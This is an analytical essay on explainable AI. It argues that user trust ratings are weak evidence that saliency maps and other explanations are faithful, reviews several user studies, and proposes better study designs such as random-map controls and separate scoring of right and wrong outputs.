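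People also prefer human-looking reasons when the task involves text. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 40 people answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, some by highlighting words. The researchers also made saliency maps of the words for a language model's answers to such questions, using integrated gradients and one other method. The human and machine maps overlapped by only 21 per cent. Another 136 people, in seven groups, then judged whether answers, half of which were wrong, were correct. They believed that an AI had produced everything they saw.

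Participants found the human maps more helpful than the machine maps. This was sensible if they were thinking of their task, because highlighting the relevant sentence makes an answer easier to check, but mistaken if they took the highlighting as a record of how an AI reached its answer. Either way, the groups did not differ significantly in performance. The group with integrated-gradients maps gave its explanations the lowest ratings but had the best average score, although with about 19 people per group, that order could be due to chance.

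Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations judged its answers less accurately. Pafla and colleagues warn that a helpful-looking explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, and they acknowledge that distrust helps when an AI is wrong half the time. Judging answers accurately may also have lowered trust, because participants who caught most of the errors knew that the AI was often wrong and had good reason to give it a low trust rating.

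## Whether trust can measure the quality of an explanation

Researchers who develop explanation methods often ask users whether an explanation makes them trust the model, and treat higher ratings as evidence that their method is good. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many such questions, including "Does the explanation provided add toward your trust of model predictions?" *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.22), so explainability would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

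That correlation concerns explainability in general, not how faithful the explanations were. Greater user trust in the model shows that an explanation is better only under further assumptions, which researchers seldom state.

### The argument behind the practice

If a good explanation is one that is faithful to the model, the reasoning seems to be:

1. Good explanations raise trust in the model, and bad ones do not.
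2. Users can tell good explanations from bad ones.
3. Differences in measured trust come from the explanation, not from the prediction or the presentation.
4. Therefore, if users trust a model more with one explanation than with another, the first explanation is better.

The argument needs both halves of the first premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method is equally likely to be good or bad, that good methods raise trust in 80 per cent of studies, and that bad ones do so in 60 per cent. After a study in which trust rose, the probability that the method is good is

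$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.57$$

The study increases the probability that the method is good only from 50 to 57 per cent. If bad methods never raised trust, the same result would have increased that probability to 100 per cent.

Shymanski and colleagues complain that most studies in the field survey users to compare the researchers' own explanations with no explanation, and they expect almost any explanation to win that comparison. Such studies cannot test whether bad explanations raise trust, because they don't deliberately include any. Studies that do include them have conflicting results. Baer and colleagues cite some in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it.

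### A faithful explanation of a bad model

A faithful explanation of a bad model should lower trust, as the maps of the wolf and husky classifier did when they showed that it relied on snow. Whether a rise in trust is good therefore depends on the model. DARPA, the American defence research agency, allowed for this in its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Atf and Lewis quote the programme's stated aim, which was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

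*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that the evidence contradicts the claim that explanations foster and calibrate trust. Fostering trust means raising it, while calibrating it means matching it to how well the model works, which means lowering trust in a bad model.

Trust ratings can miss differences between explanation methods even if researchers test explanations only on good models, for which more trust is the right response. In an invented example, two train detectors are right equally often on a set of test photographs, but the good one relies on the engine and the bad one on the rails. Method A nearly always marks the engine, whatever the model relied on, while Method B marks what the model relied on. Users rate their trust in each model from 1 to 7.

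| | Good model | Bad model | Average trust | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.40 | 0.4 |
| Method B | 5.9 | 2.8 | 4.35 | 3.1 |

Method A's average trust rating is more than a point higher than method B's. But a company that approved any model rated above 4 would approve both models after using method A, and only the good one after using method B. Method B's average is low because it exposes the bad model.

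The result also depends on which models the researchers choose. If a share *q* of the tested models are bad, the average ratings are

$$\text{A: } 5.6 - 0.4q \qquad \text{B: } 5.9 - 3.1q$$

Method B has the higher average only when *q* is below 1/9. With no bad models, trust ranks the two methods correctly, as the defender hoped, but method B leads by only 0.3 points, and slightly more attractive drawings could put method A ahead. More importantly, a test with only good models can't show whether users would notice a bad one, and helping them do so is a main reason for having explanations.

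The difference in trust between the models is a better measure than average trust, but it does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. A display that turned red for every bad model would produce a large difference without explaining anything.

### Whether users can tell

Users mostly judge plausibility, which is evidence against the second premise. The law students in the bail experiment trusted the model after reading summaries that hid its use of race and gender and rejected it after reading its actual rules. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, recommends separating human tests of whether an explanation is comprehensible from technical tests of faithfulness, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa.

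The best argument for using trust as a measure is that users do notice some bad explanations. Explanations made of random words lowered trust in one of the tweet classifiers, and average ratings fell when heat maps on curves became less correct. Even if each person judges poorly, the average of many people's ratings might still rank the better explanation higher.

Averaging partly cancels out people's errors when those errors differ, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If all viewers expect a train detector to rely on the engine, a thousand of them will prefer a false map of the engine to a true map of the rails, and the large sample will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The reply therefore holds for unfaithful explanations that are implausible, such as blotches on a wall, but fails for unfaithful explanations that are plausible.

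### What else changes a trust rating

Trust also depends on things other than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built it. In the tweet experiment, the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlighting did.

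Random assignment addresses much of this objection. If two groups see the same predictions from the same source and only the explanations differ, the difference in trust must come from the explanations. But random assignment cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of how it looks. For example, people who checked dog-breed models rated the same normal model about a point lower with integrated-gradients maps than with two other kinds.

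The task can even reverse the ranking of explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw both kinds.

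In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer, a form of forward simulation. In another, participants judged the fat content with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the published accuracy because a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
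| Trust when predicting the AI's answers, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when judging the meals, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI when it was right | 78% | 81% |
| Gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 37% | 52% |

The difference in trust was statistically significant in both experiments, but in opposite directions. A researcher who ranked the explanations by trust would have chosen the ones based on similar meals after the first experiment and the ones based on ingredients after the second. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

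People judging meals also trusted the AI more with the explanation that made them more likely to accept its mistakes. This resembles the invented example, except that the comparison here is between right and wrong answers from one AI, not between two models. The researchers suspect that the ingredient lists took more thought, so people went along with the AI to avoid the effort.

In this experiment, though, choosing the more trusted explanation would have lowered overall accuracy only slightly. With the AI right three-quarters of the time, accuracy works out at about 74 per cent with similar meals and 73 per cent with ingredients, and the researchers found no significant difference. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved in the same way, the figures would have been about 71 and 65 per cent. Choosing explanations by trust ratings is riskier when errors are common or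 have serious consequences.

The experiment also gives some support to trust ratings. People who saw either explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice (3.56 compared with 3.17), and they made better decisions (74 per cent right compared with 68). Higher trust went with better decisions when comparing an explanation with none, but not when comparing the two explanations.

### A current example

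*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* uses trust ratings to support a new way of training image models. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated maps of 20 images of clothes, everyday objects and animals. For each image, they saw a map from each of three models, without knowing which model produced which map. One of the two statements they rated from 1 to 5 was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

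One of the three models had ordinary training. The other two had adversarial training, which means they were trained on images with small changes designed to fool them. One of these two also had a step inside the network that blurs its intermediate results. All the maps showed plain gradients, so the differences between them came from the models. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for clothes and the second for the other images.

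| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on normal images | 89.9% / 90.9% | 79.9% / 80.5% | 80.3% / 80.8% |
| Accuracy on images altered to fool the model | 9.5% / 4.8% | 67.7% / 54.3% | 66.8% / 53.9% |
| Concentration of the map, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
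| Faithfulness score | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.24 |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the model that was most accurate on normal images. The faithfulness score, which measures the effect of removing a map's highest-ranked pixels, hardly differed between the three kinds of map. This score is only a rough guide here, because it also depends on how each model reacts to missing pixels. The maps differed much more in how concentrated they were, and many students described the ordinary model's maps as too noisy. The ratings therefore fit a preference for tidy maps at least as well as a preference for faithful ones.

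The students' distrust was partly warranted if they took the speckled maps as a sign of a fragile model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* argues mathematically, for a very simple model, that gradient maps are unstable when the model's output bends sharply in response to small changes in the input. Speckled maps could therefore be a sign of fragility, and the ordinary model was easy to fool. But the students rated a statement about the classification in front of them, and accuracy on normal images is more relevant to that.

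The study had no condition in which students rated random maps made without a model. Adding one would help decide between these readings, provided the random maps were as concentrated and smooth as the best-rated real ones. If these random maps also scored about 3.1, the ratings would reflect how concentrated and smooth a map was. If they scored about 2, the students must have been responding to where the colour fell, but we still wouldn't know whether they preferred places the model had used or places that merely seemed plausible.

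Having participants rate a worthless map would also give the scale a reference point. The highest average, 3.14, is barely above the midpoint, and without that comparison it's hard to say whether this is a good result. The paper also measures stability and faithfulness by computer, but its claim that people find the new maps more trustworthy depends on the trust ratings.

### Justified trust

One response to these problems is to give credit only for trust that the model deserves. Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, distinguish justified positive trust from justified negative trust. Let *C* be the set of images that a model gets right and *W* the set it gets wrong. After seeing explanations, a person says for each image whether she expects the model to succeed or fail. In the simplest case,

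$$\text{JPT} = \frac{\text{images in } C \text{ where she expects success}}{\text{all images in } C} \qquad \text{JNT} = \frac{\text{images in } W \text{ where she expects failure}}{\text{all images in } W}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right. A person who expects it to succeed every time has a justified positive trust of 100 per cent and a justified negative trust of 0. Someone who expects success on 72 of the 80 images and failure on 15 of the other 20 has scores of 90 and 75 per cent. She trusts the model less overall, expecting success on 77 images rather than 100, but she knows much more about it. The two scores must be kept separate or combined with care, because a person who always expects success and one who always expects failure both total 100 per cent without having learned anything about the model.

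Akula and colleagues applied this idea to a system that finds body parts in photographs and recognises what people are doing. It can detect an arm directly or infer it from smaller parts or from the rest of the body. They randomly assigned 120 people without a background in computer vision to three groups. One saw only the system's answers, another also saw saliency maps, and the third used X-ToM, a program that explains the system through a dialogue. The person tries to recognise what a blurred photograph shows and asks where things are, and the program sharpens the parts that the system used.

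In the test, participants saw new photographs and answered questions about the system, such as which of four pictures it would correctly detect the left arm in. People who had used X-ToM scored significantly higher on both kinds of justified trust. People who had seen saliency maps did no better than those who had seen only the answers, and the saliency-map group reported relying on the system less.

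The result is a reason for caution about saliency maps, but the test favoured X-ToM because it covered the system's three ways of finding a body part, which X-ToM's dialogue was designed to reveal and a saliency map doesn't show. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 40 people, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the maps.

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a later study by some of the same researchers, is an example of how misleading a claim of no difference can be. Participants without a background in the field studied 25 images and then had to identify a model's answers for eight new ones. They scored 21.4 per cent without explanations, 24.0 per cent with CAM saliency maps, 29.2 per cent with GradCAM and 37.6 per cent with SmoothGrad. Yet the paper reports that the maps did not differ significantly from no explanation and concludes that they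 are ineffective at increasing trust.

Each group had only 12 people, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the maps don't work. It is also doubtful that SmoothGrad's result was non-significant. Its 16-point lead is about four times the standard error of that lead if the published plus-or-minus figures are standard errors. The ratio is even higher if they are standard deviations, as the paper labels them.

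These scores also don't match the paper's definition of justified trust, which adds the two percentages. On that definition, anyone who expected every answer to be right would score 100. The paper puts random guessing at 6.6 per cent, which suggests that participants predicted which of about 15 answers the model would give. This task is forward simulation, which measures understanding more than trust.

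### Studies that could support the inference

Four changes to study design would make trust ratings more informative. They address different weaknesses in the argument, so a study would ideally combine them.

**Random-map controls** test whether ratings depend on what a map shows. The random maps should match the real ones in colour, blur and concentration, because otherwise people may just prefer one style of drawing. A stricter control would use real maps of the wrong image or the wrong model, which look exactly like real explanations. The uninformative maps in the experiments with wolves, leaves and foxes were a similar control for measuring understanding. If people trust random maps as much as real ones, a high rating for the real maps is not evidence of their quality.

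Researchers can use **planted faults** to test whether trust falls when it should. They train one sound model and one with a known defect, then show people explanations of both on images where the two models give the same correct answers, so any difference in trust must come from the explanations. *CX-ToM* describes a small test with two networks, one known to be more accurate. People who saw GradCAM maps picked the better network, but their average confidence was 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 7.7 for people who saw the explanations the paper proposes. With four people per group, the test illustrates the design but provides little evidence about the methods. Planted faults also tend to be easier to notice than real ones, so success with them is a minimum requirement.

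**Separate scores for right and wrong outputs** prevent overtrust from looking like success. *HIVE* (2021), a set of user studies with nearly 1,000 participants, tested four kinds of visual explanation. The results suggest that explanations led people to trust predictions even when these were wrong, and did not let them tell right predictions from wrong ones. An average trust rating would have counted this as a success. A simple alternative is

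$$\text{separation} = \text{share of right outputs accepted} - \text{share of wrong outputs accepted}$$

This separation equals JPT + JNT − 1 if accepting an output means expecting it to be right. It is zero for someone who accepts everything or nothing. If agreeing with the AI counts as accepting its answer, the separation in the experiment with meals was 0.78 − 0.37 = 0.41 for similar meals and 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29 for ingredients, although trust was higher for ingredients.

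A yes-or-no decision about each output also has the advantage that people don't have to put a number on a vague concept. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate several qualities on fine-grained scales, because people can differ greatly in how they assign such numbers. The same criticism applies to a seven-point scale for trust.

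Researchers use **equivalence tests** to support a claim that people trust two explanations equally. The confidence interval for the difference in trust, usually a 90 per cent interval, has to lie entirely between −*δ* and *δ*. Researchers have to choose the margin *δ* before they see the data, because afterwards they could always find one wide enough to contain the interval.

Such a test takes more people than most of these studies have had. If the true difference is zero and the ratings have a standard deviation of *σ*, an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence requires, in each group, about

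$$n \approx 17\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study would need about 155 people per group to rule out a difference of half a point or more. A study with 12 people per group, as in *CX-ToM*, could only rule out very large differences, of about 1.2 standard deviations (1.8 points) or more.

Researchers who want to use trust to measure explanation quality could apply the same margin, requiring in advance that real maps score more than half a point higher on trust than matched random ones. A tiny but statistically significant difference would then not be enough.

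### When trust is the goal

Sometimes an explanation is meant to make people accept a system or feel comfortable with it. Suppose tests have shown that a hospital's scheduling software is reliable, but nurses ignore its suggestions because they find them mysterious. The hospital wants explanations that persuade the nurses to use the software. Asking the nurses whether they trust it then directly measures what the hospital wants, and the hospital doesn't need to infer from their trust that the explanations are faithful.

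Trust ratings can also help when acceptance matters only because people must accept an explanation before they will use it. A perfectly faithful map is of little use if people dislike it and never look at it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that trust and preference may predict whether users intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations, so they recommend using ratings to complement performance measures, not replace them.

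This defence holds only if someone has established by other means that the model deserves trust, since users' ratings cannot show that. The explanation must also be honest, because a placebo or a misleading summary may reassure people just as well. Atf and Lewis cite a distinction between trust enforcement, which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and trust empowerment, which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. A nurse who reads an honest account of the software and still declines to use it would lower the hospital's trust ratings, but she might have noticed a problem with night shifts that the tests had missed.
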